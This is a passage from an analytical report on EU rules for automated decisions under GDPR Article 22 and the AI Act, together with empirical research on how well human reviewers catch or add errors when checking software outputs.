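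At the retailer, 380 of the 400 applicants get a rejection letter if nobody acts. If the recruiter never opens the bookkeeper's application, software alone has rejected her, and the retailer needs an exception. The EU's data protection authorities accept in their *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-making and Profiling* (adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018) that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist. They also hold that an automated decision is not "necessary" where an effective and less intrusive method exists. One recruiter can read 400 applications in about 33 hours, so the retailer would struggle to rely on the contract exception. It would also struggle to rely on consent, because an applicant who must accept the software or lose her chance of the job has hardly agreed freely.

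The retailer's safest course is therefore to have a person make the decision. But it then has to show that she really made it.

### Real and token involvement

According to the same guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies machine-generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. Review must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities also want organisations to record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

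The welfare caseworker with four minutes per file has the authority, and probably the competence, to reject a fraud flag. But she has no time to compare the statements from the father's two accounts, so she cannot consider all the relevant data. The guidelines set no minimum time, but the office has a weak case that she made the decision if it allows four minutes for a check that takes 15. If a court found that she did not make it, the family would keep its Article 22 rights even though her name is on the file.

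The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach on 4 April 2023 in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed because it suspected them of fraud. Uber's software had flagged suspicious patterns, and Uber argued that staff in Kraków had then investigated and made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic. Uber had not adequately explained what the staff did or how qualified they were, and nobody had heard from the drivers before the decisions were made. The court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated.

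In a companion ruling, the same court treated Uber's automated allocation of rides and calculation of fares as decisions that significantly affect drivers. A single ride matters little, but together the allocations and fares determine what a driver earns.

The ruling on closed accounts depended on what Uber could prove. This favours drivers, who cannot see what happens in an office in Kraków, and it fits the GDPR's rule that an organisation must be able to demonstrate its compliance. However, companies may also be able to win such cases through better paperwork. A company could write a page of reasons for every closed account without its staff ever disagreeing with the software. Figures on how often staff disagree would help, but a low rate may mean either that the staff are careless or that the software is good.

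### A credit score that was itself the decision

In the Uber case, the same company ran the software and employed the reviewers. In *SCHUFA*, which the CJEU decided on 7 December 2023, one company produced the score and another used it.

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. It assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and predicts that she will behave as the group has. After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman called OQ in the judgment, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, took the decisions.

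Noguera explains in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* that an employee of the bank made the final decision. Both companies could therefore dispute that Article 22 applied to them, the bank by pointing to its employee and SCHUFA by pointing to the bank. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint in 2020, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. The table applies the five questions to the facts.

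| Question | The facts | The answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a decision? | SCHUFA calculated how likely OQ was to repay a loan | Yes. The term is broad enough to cover the result of such a calculation |
| Is it solely automated? | Software produced the score from her personal data | Yes. Nobody disputed that this was profiling |
| Is the effect serious? | When the score is too low, the bank refuses the loan in almost all cases | Yes. The bank "draws strongly" on the score |
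| Does an exception apply? | The only candidate was a section of Germany's data protection act | The CJEU left this to the Wiesbaden court |
| Which safeguards follow? | The German law would have to provide them | At least human intervention, a chance to give one's view and a right to contest, plus measures against errors and discrimination |

The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the German section could serve as an exception, because the section regulates how companies use a score, not how an agency produces one. Without a valid exception, SCHUFA would be breaking the prohibition. The CJEU also held that a national law cannot permit profiling that disregards the GDPR's general principles, and cannot fix in advance how a company's interests weigh against a person's.

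The judgment is unusual because whether SCHUFA has taken a decision depends on what the bank does afterwards. The same score is a decision if the bank nearly always follows it, but may be only information if the bank gives it modest weight.

The Court had a practical reason for this. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand that SCHUFA explain the logic behind her score, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. The bank could not explain it either, because it generally does not know how the agency calculates its scores.

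### How adding a human can remove rights

An applicant refused a loan after careful human review has fewer rights afterwards than one refused by software alone, even though the decision procedure was better. A lender that refuses loans by software alone needs an exception to the ban on solely automated decisions, must give applicants meaningful information about the logic involved, and must let them have a person reconsider the refusal. At a second lender, a loan officer spends twenty minutes on the applicant's score and the rest of his file before refusing. Her decision is not solely automated, so Article 22 gives him no right to contest it or have anyone look at it again. He can still ask to see his data and have errors corrected.

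This is partly justified, because a right to human intervention matters less when a competent human has just made the decision. But a wrong score may have misled the loan officer, and the applicant cannot discover that without an explanation and a way to object. The second lender's procedure does not provide either.

The rule also gives the first lender a reason to hire a clerk. A clerk who approves everything does not change the decision's legal status, but the applicant would have to suspect that the clerk's role is a formality and then challenge a lender that holds all the evidence. Noguera reports that before *SCHUFA*, companies believed that having a human at the last step was enough to keep them outside Article 22.

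*SCHUFA* rules out this route when an outside agency supplies the score and the lender draws strongly on it. The clerk's involvement then no longer shields the agency, because the relevant decision was made before the file reached the clerk. Noguera expects the ruling to affect health, insurance, housing and perhaps employment.

The reach of the ruling is less clear, because the Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to draw "strongly" on it. A lender that refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores surely does so in "almost all cases", but nobody can be certain about one that refuses 700. The legality of the agency's scoring depends on its customers' refusal rates, which the agency may not know.

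In its argument about a gap in protection, the Court also assumed three parties: the person, the agency and the lender. A welfare office that builds its own fraud score knows how the score works and takes the decision itself, so it cannot send the claimant elsewhere for an explanation. The Court's broad concept of a decision might cover an in-house score, but its ruling concerns an agency and a third party. The main question for the office is still whether the caseworker's review is real. The retailer's case resembles *SCHUFA* if the provider scores the applicants on its own servers and for its own account, but it resembles the welfare office's case if the retailer runs the software itself.

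Even a successful applicant may have rights against the agency rather than the bank. An employee at the agency can correct her score but cannot give her a loan, so she would have to apply to the bank again. The ruling does not help the second lender's applicant, because a human with real influence decided his case and the score was only one consideration.

### What the person can have explained

The CJEU said more about the explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. She wanted to know how the assessment worked.

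The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets the standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

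For example, the company might write: "Your score was 41 and the threshold was 55. If you had lived at your address for three years instead of one, your score would have been 58." If the customer has lived there for six years, she now knows which record to correct. The explanation helps her less if the record is right and she objects to the rule. She still does not learn why moving house should count against anyone, or whether the rule works mainly against young people and migrants. A dozen different changes might also have raised her score enough, and the company chooses which to mention.

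A company also cannot refuse just by invoking trade secrets, as SCHUFA did with OQ. It must give the information it wants to protect to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved.

But the Court was interpreting a right to information about automated decisions under Article 22, so the applicant whose loan officer spent twenty minutes on his file may not have that right.

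Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap, because it does not contain the word "solely". It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those for credit scoring and recruitment. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The bookkeeper could ask for this explanation even if a recruiter had read her whole application and rejected it.

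Article 86 does not entitle her to a new decision, to a human reviewer or to contest the result. It also puts the duty to explain on the deployer, who may know as little about the software as OQ's bank knew about her score. Because the right depends on the high-risk classification, which the EU has postponed, it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

### Gates and switches

The GDPR and the AI Act seem to require different things of the human. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* explains the difference by the human's causal role. A human-in-the-loop is constitutive because the process cannot produce a decision without her. A human-on-the-loop is corrective because she can redirect a process that already runs by default. An influential scale of automation places a computer that acts if a human approves one level below a computer that acts unless a human vetoes in time. On this causal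 account, moving up that one level changes the human's role from constitutive to corrective.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* reads the wording of Article 22 as calling for a gate, and Article 14 of the AI Act as calling for a switch, together with the preparation and capacity to use it. Applied to the welfare office, the distinction gives these results:

| What the caseworker does | Her role | Article 22 of the GDPR | Oversight under Article 14 |
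|---|---|---|---|
| Studies each file and decides whether to stop the payment | Constitutive | Does not apply | Possible, but she is checking a process she belongs to |
| Clicks "approve" on every flag without reading the file | Constitutive in form only | Applies, according to the authorities' guidelines | Ineffective |
| Watches a list of automatic suspensions and releases some | Corrective | Applies at least to suspensions she has not examined | Effective if she has the training, time and information |
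| Studies last month's suspensions and adjusts the threshold | Corrective, for future decisions | Applies to the suspensions already made | Useful, but too late for last month's families |

An office can therefore have excellent oversight under the AI Act and still break the GDPR. Even if the caseworker who watches the list is alert and well trained, and lifts every mistaken suspension she finds, software alone has suspended the payments she has not reviewed. The office needs a law that authorises those automated suspensions and provides safeguards.

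A suspension that she examines and deliberately leaves in place is harder to classify. She made no causal difference, since the payment would have stopped anyway. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* adds that her oversight still serves a purpose, because she would have prevented a defective output. If she considered the whole file and had the authority to release the payment, an office could reasonably argue that she took the decision. The office would need a record of her review, since an unchanged file looks the same whether or not she studied it.

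The caseworker's causal role also does not show whether her judgment is independent. Some people could reach the same judgment without the system they work with, while others depend on what it shows them. If the caseworker sees only the transactions that the software has highlighted in red, she may have to approve every payment and still have no basis for disagreeing with the software.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* also objects that a person who rubber-stamps every output can satisfy the wording of Article 22. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but less so of the law as courts apply it, since Uber lost even though its staff formally made the decisions. The more lasting difference is that Article 22 gives rights to the affected person, whereas Article 14 imposes a design duty on the provider, so a family that has lost its rent money cannot use Article 14 to make anyone reopen its file.

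### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. This proposal is separate from the regulation that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The amendment would replace the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a statement that such decisions are allowed only under the three existing exceptions. It would also make clear that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it.

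The Commission's reason is legal certainty, and the point about necessity is partly persuasive. Given enough time, a human could take almost any decision about a contract. If the exception were unavailable whenever a human could decide, companies could almost never use it. An online lender that promises an answer within a minute would then have to rely on consent or a special law, or employ staff around the clock. If the lender could use the exception, the customer would still have the right to have a person reconsider a refusal.

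EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights organisations, objected that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also warned that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier.

A rule that allows automated decisions only in three cases still prohibits them in all others, and a court could read the new opening sentence that way, so the criticism of it is somewhat overstated. The change to "necessary" matters more. At present the retailer would find it hard to argue that it needs software to reject 380 people. Under the proposal it could argue that automated rejection serves the hiring process and that the recruiter's 33 hours are irrelevant. Applicants could still ask for a human, but only after the rejection, and many would not.

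The Council of the EU seems to have moved away from part of the plan. An early compromise text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. The preamble of the Council's later text, *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, again describes Article 22 as a right. But the text appears to keep the Commission's point that a company may automate a decision that a human could have taken, and adds that the company should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. This addition helps customers less than it may seem, because the company would compare automated methods only with each other, not with a human decision.

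The member states' governments were due to agree a common position at the end of June, but eight of them, led by Germany, asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*. That month, two European Parliament committees published a joint draft report, which MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes as largely preserving the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions.

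The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026. Summaries in Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) list several changes to the GDPR but none to Article 22. This suggests that any remaining change is small, though a summary can leave out a sentence that matters a great deal to lenders. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks with the Parliament will begin only once it has agreed its own position. The original wording of Article 22 therefore still applies in December 2026.

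### Stronger rights for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further than Article 22 for people who work through platforms such as Uber. Its rules on automated management cover self-employed people as well as employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other decision that is equally harmful to the worker. Unlike Article 22, this rule has no exception for consent or contractual necessity.

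Suppose a platform's software flags a driver for possibly faking trips. It can alert a member of staff, but it may not close the driver's account. If the staff member closes it, the platform must give the driver written reasons by the day the closure takes effect. He can discuss the facts with a contact person who has the competence, training and authority to explain the decision. He can also request a review, and the platform must send him a precise and reasoned reply within two weeks. If the closure infringed his rights, the platform must correct it, or compensate him if correction is impossible.

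These rights to an explanation and a review cover decisions that automated systems take or merely support. The platform therefore cannot avoid these obligations by adding a human to the process, so the paradox of Article 22 does not arise. A general law could use the same wording for decisions about loans, jobs and benefits.

The directive also requires platforms to employ enough reviewers and give them the authority to override the software, and forbids platforms from dismissing or disciplining them for doing so. This protects a reviewer who might otherwise approve a bad closure to please her manager. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their systems' individual decisions affect workers, with the workers' representatives taking part. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take the necessary steps, which can include changing the system or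 no longer using it.

The requirement that "a human being" must decide still leaves room for token involvement, since someone in Kraków who closes 200 accounts a day would meet it. National courts will have to decide how much she must do, and the Amsterdam ruling gives them a sensible starting point: what she examined, how qualified she was and whether anyone listened to the driver.

The article on explanation and review also excludes workers who count as business users under a 2019 regulation on online platforms. Business users can include self-employed people who offer services to consumers through a platform, so some drivers may have to rely on the 2019 regulation's rules on suspensions and complaints. The Commission proposed to repeal that regulation in the same Digital Omnibus, but the Council's text of May 2026 would keep those rules.

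## How well people detect and correct machine errors

Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 14 of the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive all rely on a person to notice when software is wrong. In experiments and in practice, people often miss its errors. They also add new ones by overriding software that was right.

### When review lowers the error rate

The error formula from the discussion of the Charter can be rewritten in terms of the system's accuracy. For a yes-or-no decision, let *a* be the probability that the system is right, *h* the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. The final error rate is

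(1 − *a*)(1 − *h*) + *a* × *f*

Suppose fraud-detection software classifies 9,500 of 10,000 claims correctly, and a caseworker reviews them all. She corrects 40 per cent of the 500 errors, which leaves 300, but she also wrongly overrides 3 per cent of the correct results, which adds 285. After her review, 585 claims are wrong, and the error rate has risen from 5 per cent to 5.85 per cent.

She breaks even when *f* equals *h*(1 − *a*)/*a*. The table shows this limit for someone who corrects 40 per cent of the errors.

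| Accuracy of the system | Largest share of correct outputs she can reverse without making results worse |
|---|---|
| 80% | 10% |
| 95% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 0.4% |
| 99.9% | 0.04% |

The limit falls as the system improves because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to override by mistake. The reviewer may also catch a smaller share of the errors. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how the EU's own institutions use personal data, people become less vigilant when obvious failures are rare (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). If the caseworker corrects only 20 per cent of the errors of a system that is 99 per cent accurate, her limit falls to 0.2 per cent, or one mistaken override in 500 correct outputs.

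The formula counts every error equally. In the first example, the 200 corrected errors might all have been wrongly stopped payments, and the 285 new ones might all have been payments that should have stopped. If a wrongly stopped payment does five times as much harm as a wrongly continued one, the review was worthwhile even though it added more errors than it corrected. The formula also leaves out the value of hearing a claimant and explaining the decision to her.

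Review may also deter carelessness, because a provider that expects reviewers to expose its mistakes has a reason to test its software more carefully. But the EDPS warns that organisations may instead neglect testing because they assume a human will catch any errors. If so, review lowers *a*, which is fixed in the formula.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A caseworker commits an error of commission when she stops a payment because of a mistaken fraud flag, and an error of omission when she overlooks a forged payslip because the software did not flag it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises this research, contrasts over-reliance with disuse, in which people ignore a useful aid, often because it has given too many false alarms.

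Researchers studied automation bias in aviation, medicine and the military long before today's AI. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey explained it in 2010 by how people divide their attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of the bias with AI tools as well, though its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions. People may follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error or because they think the machine is more reliable than they are. A clearer screen might help people notice errors, but people who trust the machine too much need evidence of how often it is wrong.

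An experiment with radiologists shows how large the effect can be. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to a standard category. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong | Overall error rate on the 40 mammograms |
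|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The last column applies the formula to the published averages, assuming that the second column describes the 28 correct suggestions in that set. The suggestions alone were wrong 30 per cent of the time, so only the very experienced radiologists did better, and they did only slightly better.

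The study is small, and the ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Real software that works well for months before it fails gives its users the same reason. A comparison with radiologists who saw no suggestions would show more directly how much of the drop in accuracy the wrong suggestions caused.

### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

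The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found a different pattern among people who choose job applicants and borrowers. Its study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public play the applicants. These people added up numbers for five minutes, which stood for doing a job, and decided how much of an investment's return to send back to a lender, which stood for repaying a loan. The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict how the applicants would perform. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models left out both.

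Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 professionals had no AI, 474 saw recommendations from a fair model and 477 saw recommendations from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software, rather than automation bias.

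The recommendations still affected who was successful. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. These findings are compatible because a slight influence adds up when it always favours the same group. If software changes five choices in every hundred, and every change favours a man, individual recruiters may not notice, but women as a group lose jobs.

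The experiment was a hard test of oversight because the professionals earned money by choosing applicants who performed well, not by preventing discrimination, and the generic models were more accurate than the fair ones. Someone with an explicit duty to look for bias might do better, but many real employers reward their staff in a similar way. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they represented their employer's perspective and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

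People may also follow advice selectively. In two experiments about predictions of teachers' performance, participants showed no automation bias when other evidence contradicted the prediction. They followed the advice more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested Dutch police officers with a mock predictive policing system. The officers followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not change their trust in the system.

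Such people can correct faulty software when their own judgement is sound, but they also reject good advice that contradicts their prejudices. Review is least useful when the reviewer shares the software's bias, because she then has no reason to object. A fraud score trained on past decisions by the reviewer's own office could easily share her bias.

The AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of that choice. Article 14 does not mention algorithm aversion or selective reliance. An employer that trained its recruiters only to distrust the software might make both worse.

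### Whether a human improves on a good machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest comparison of people, AI and the two together. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's models existed. To make experiments with different scales comparable, the paper expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

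| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Human with AI, against the human alone | +0.64 |
| Human with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 |

AI therefore helped people on average, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. An office deciding whether to add a reviewer should compare the combination with the software alone, so the last two rows matter most. If the software decides better than the staff, these averages suggest that giving the staff the final say will make decisions less accurate. Staff will probably improve the results if the software is less accurate than they are.

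Two tasks from one of these experiments show the difference. The AI was 73 per cent accurate at both, but it helped people with one task and was more accurate than they were at the other.

| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The formula implies that people corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's mistakes about birds. With the hotel reviews, they reversed more correct answers than wrong ones. If they corrected 40 per cent of the AI's mistakes, they must also have changed about 20 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain both results.

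The experiments behind these averages differed greatly. Many used platforms the researchers had built themselves, and participants ranged from doctors to online workers. The analysis excludes tasks that a human or an AI could not do alone. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, the arrangement most welfare offices and employers would use.

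Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the human and the AI perform better together than either does alone. An office that does not expect synergy can still have a good reason to employ an overseer. For example, it may need someone to restart payments after a software failure, even if that person should leave ordinary outputs alone.

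Newer models may change the results in either direction. Language models give fluent explanations that make their answers seem more credible, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* notes. Newer models may also make fewer mistakes, so an overseer has less to correct.

The grading workshops by Faas and colleagues used a more recent model, OpenAI's o4-mini. Participants were more positive about looking for the AI's particular weaknesses and making sure borderline cases were graded fairly than about checking every answer. The workshops did not measure how many mistakes overseers find, so they give no values of *h* and *f* for current models. An office using such a model would have to measure them itself.

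### What override rates reveal

Outside the laboratory, auditors often look at how frequently staff disagree with the software. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS says this raises questions about whether the officers exercised their own judgement.

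The figure alone is not enough to answer those questions. If the software were right in 95 per cent of cases, a perfect reviewer would follow it exactly that often. If it were right in only 80 per cent, officers who followed it in 95 per cent would leave errors in at least 15 per cent of all cases.

A higher override rate is not necessarily better either. The caseworker in the first example overrode 485 of 10,000 outputs, of which 200 were wrong and 285 were correct. A colleague could also override 485 outputs, of which 450 were wrong and 35 were correct. Their override rates would be identical, but the error rate would be 5.85 per cent after the caseworker's review and 0.85 per cent after her colleague's.

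Auditors need to know whether staff override the right cases, but they may not be able to tell from the outcome. If VioGén rates a woman's risk as high, the police protect her and no violence follows, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. Auditors could give a random sample of old files to experienced officers who see neither the rating nor the original decision. These officers can also be wrong, but their judgements would give an independent estimate of how many errors the first officers corrected and how many they added.

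Working conditions can also explain why overrides are rare. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used software to sort unemployed people into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines for doing so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Where a manager prohibits overrides, we can't infer from a low rate how accurate the software is or how carefully the advisers read the files.

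Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, had similar problems. Software compared tax data with the income claimants had reported and produced debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and could override the software, but their performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and investigations found that many staff processed notices without proper review.

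### Twelve false assumptions

The EDPS collects these and other cases under 12 assumptions that organisations often make about human oversight. The table restates them briefly.

| Assumption | Example from the EDPS |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in expected conditions | In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a human | Babylon Health's symptom checker in Britain failed to recognise some heart attacks |
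| Automation does not influence human judgement | Wrong suggestions made radiologists less accurate |
| A decision is not automated if a human supervises it | Police in Durham often followed software that rated suspects' risk of reoffending |
| The human has authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to change how Britain's exam regulator applied its 2020 grading algorithm |
| Humans and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots had too little information and training to deal with an automatic system that pushed the nose down |
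| The human has suitable means to override | Polish advisers lacked time and guidance, and some managers prohibited overrides |
| Explanations improve oversight | Simple explanations of wrong recommendations misled clinicians |
| Oversight can compensate for a bad system | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge IBM Watson's unsafe cancer recommendations |
| The human knows what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked the training to interpret a score for the risk of partner violence |
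| The human is able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a show on her phone when it killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
| The human has fitting intentions | Robodebt staff worked to targets that rewarded volume over accuracy |

The EDPS selected cases in which something went wrong, so the cases do not show how often each assumption fails. Some could also illustrate several rows. The Boeing crashes, for example, concern training and information at least as much as combining humans with machines.

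The list is still a good basis for an inspection because it separates problems that look alike. The Polish advisers and the Uber driver all failed to intervene, and more training would not have been enough for any of them. The advisers needed time and permission to intervene, while the driver needed a task that would keep her attention.

### Attempts to improve review

A reviewer can make her own decision before she sees the software's output. This reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, and the EDPS says that clinicians in some AI-assisted radiology workflows already work this way. But the reviewer then has to do the whole task, which removes most of the time saved by the software. The method is practical for a few serious decisions, such as ending someone's disability benefit, but less so for the retailer's recruiter, who would have to assess all 400 applications herself.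 It also does not settle what a reviewer should do when she and the software disagree.

Explanations have a mixed record. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians in which wrong recommendations for antidepressant treatment reduced the clinicians' accuracy when paired with limited but easily understood explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference across their experiments.

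According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A fraud flag that reads "undeclared income, 87 out of 100" is easy to understand but hard to check. If the flag listed the father's deposits and the account each came from, the caseworker could see within a minute that the father was moving his own money. The office should therefore test whether an explanation helps its staff find errors, since one they like may only make them more confident.

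The EDPS also recommends that software show how confident it is in each output. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from this either. Confidence scores may be more useful for choosing which cases people should review.

Suppose the fraud software marks 2,000 of its 10,000 outputs as doubtful, and these contain 400 of its 500 errors. The caseworker reviews only the doubtful outputs, with the same skill as before. She corrects 160 errors and wrongly reverses 48 correct outputs. That leaves 388 errors, compared with 500 from the software alone and 585 when she reviewed every output, and she reads only a fifth as many files. This works only if the software's errors are concentrated in the outputs it marks as doubtful. If it were wrong about the father with two accounts but did not mark that output as doubtful, the caseworker would not review his file.

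AI systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. An office that compares only accuracy when it buys software could have a third more review work than it needed.

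To keep baggage screeners alert, airport security software inserts fictional images of weapons or other threats among the X-rays of real bags at unpredictable times, then tells the screener whether she found them. The EDPS recommends similar methods for other oversight tasks but gives no figures for their effect. An office could add invented claims to the caseworker's queue, as long as they could never affect a real claimant. As with AESIA's forced-error test, the office should also include correct outputs that look suspicious, or staff will learn to override the system too often.

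Training works better when people experience the software's failures. The EDPS cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. By contrast, the radiologists in the mammography experiment first saw ten correct suggestions in a row. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment knew that the generic AI could discriminate, but it still influenced them. A warning on the screen, one way to satisfy Article 14's requirement on automation bias, is therefore likely to have little effect. A caseworker would probably learn more from spending an hour on 20 of the software's real mistakes.

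People who oversee AI also need to learn how their decisions turned out. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they had no feedback on their own performance or the AI's. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Centre's summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. A welfare office could tell each caseworker which of her decisions claimants successfully appealed. But appeals reveal only some errors, because people who wrongly receive money do not appeal, and neither do many who wrongly lose it.

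The EDPS asks organisations to give reviewers more time per file, citing aviation research in which time pressure could make automation bias worse. But time alone will not help a reviewer who lacks the relevant documents or shares the software's bias.

A second reviewer can also help, as in the AI Act's rule on biometric matches. The EDPS calls this a sequential check if the second reviewer sees the first's decision and then confirms or challenges it. In a parallel check, both review the case without knowing the other's verdict, which doubles the work.

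Where the volume is too high for either, staff can review a sample. If the software is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one error. But if 2 per cent of claimants have two bank accounts, the sample will contain only about six of them, too few to reveal most problems specific to that group. The EDPS therefore recommends representative sampling and more scrutiny of high-risk and low-confidence cases. It also points out that sampling usually finds errors after the decisions have taken effect. This is too late for a family that has lost its rent money, unless the office then searches for everyone affected by the same error.

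Vaccaro and colleagues favour dividing the task so that the AI does only the parts it does clearly better. In a welfare office, software could add up income from bank statements while the caseworker asks why a claimant missed an appointment. This is promising because it gives the caseworker a job she can do well, but only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed used a fixed division of this kind. The average gain was 0.22, which was not statistically significant with so few results.

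### Loss of skill

Many of these measures assume that the reviewer could do the task herself. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation makes this difficult. Engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check the machine's work. They also leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, which are often the hardest.

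Lack of practice and understanding can be disastrous in an emergency. The EDPS gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The pilots had relied on automated systems they did not fully understand, and their training had not prepared them to fly the aircraft manually when those systems failed.

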